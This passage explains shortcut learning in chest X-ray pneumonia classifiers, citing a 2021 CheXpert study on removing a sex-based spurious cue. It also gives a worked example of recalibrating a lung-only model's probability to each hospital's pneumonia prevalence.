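*Causally motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (2021) shows a similar difference on CheXpert. The researchers removed many women without pneumonia from the training data, which made sex a clue to the disease. Their method, which combined a penalty with weights that correct for the skew, was the most accurate when the association changed in the test data. When the association stayed the same, it did about as well as an ordinary network trained with similar weights. Two rival penalties reduced accuracy, which the researchers attribute to a form of invariance that did not fit the causes of the correlation.

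An engineer can also remove cues that identify the hospital from the image and account for the hospital's pneumonia prevalence separately. Suppose a model that reads only the lungs gives a patient a 30 per cent probability of pneumonia, calibrated to the pooled prevalence of 15.5 per cent. The recalibration formula turns this into 50 per cent at hospital A and 2 per cent at hospital B, provided that pneumonia looks the same at both. The adjustment then uses a prevalence that staff can see and update, rather than a metal letter in the image.
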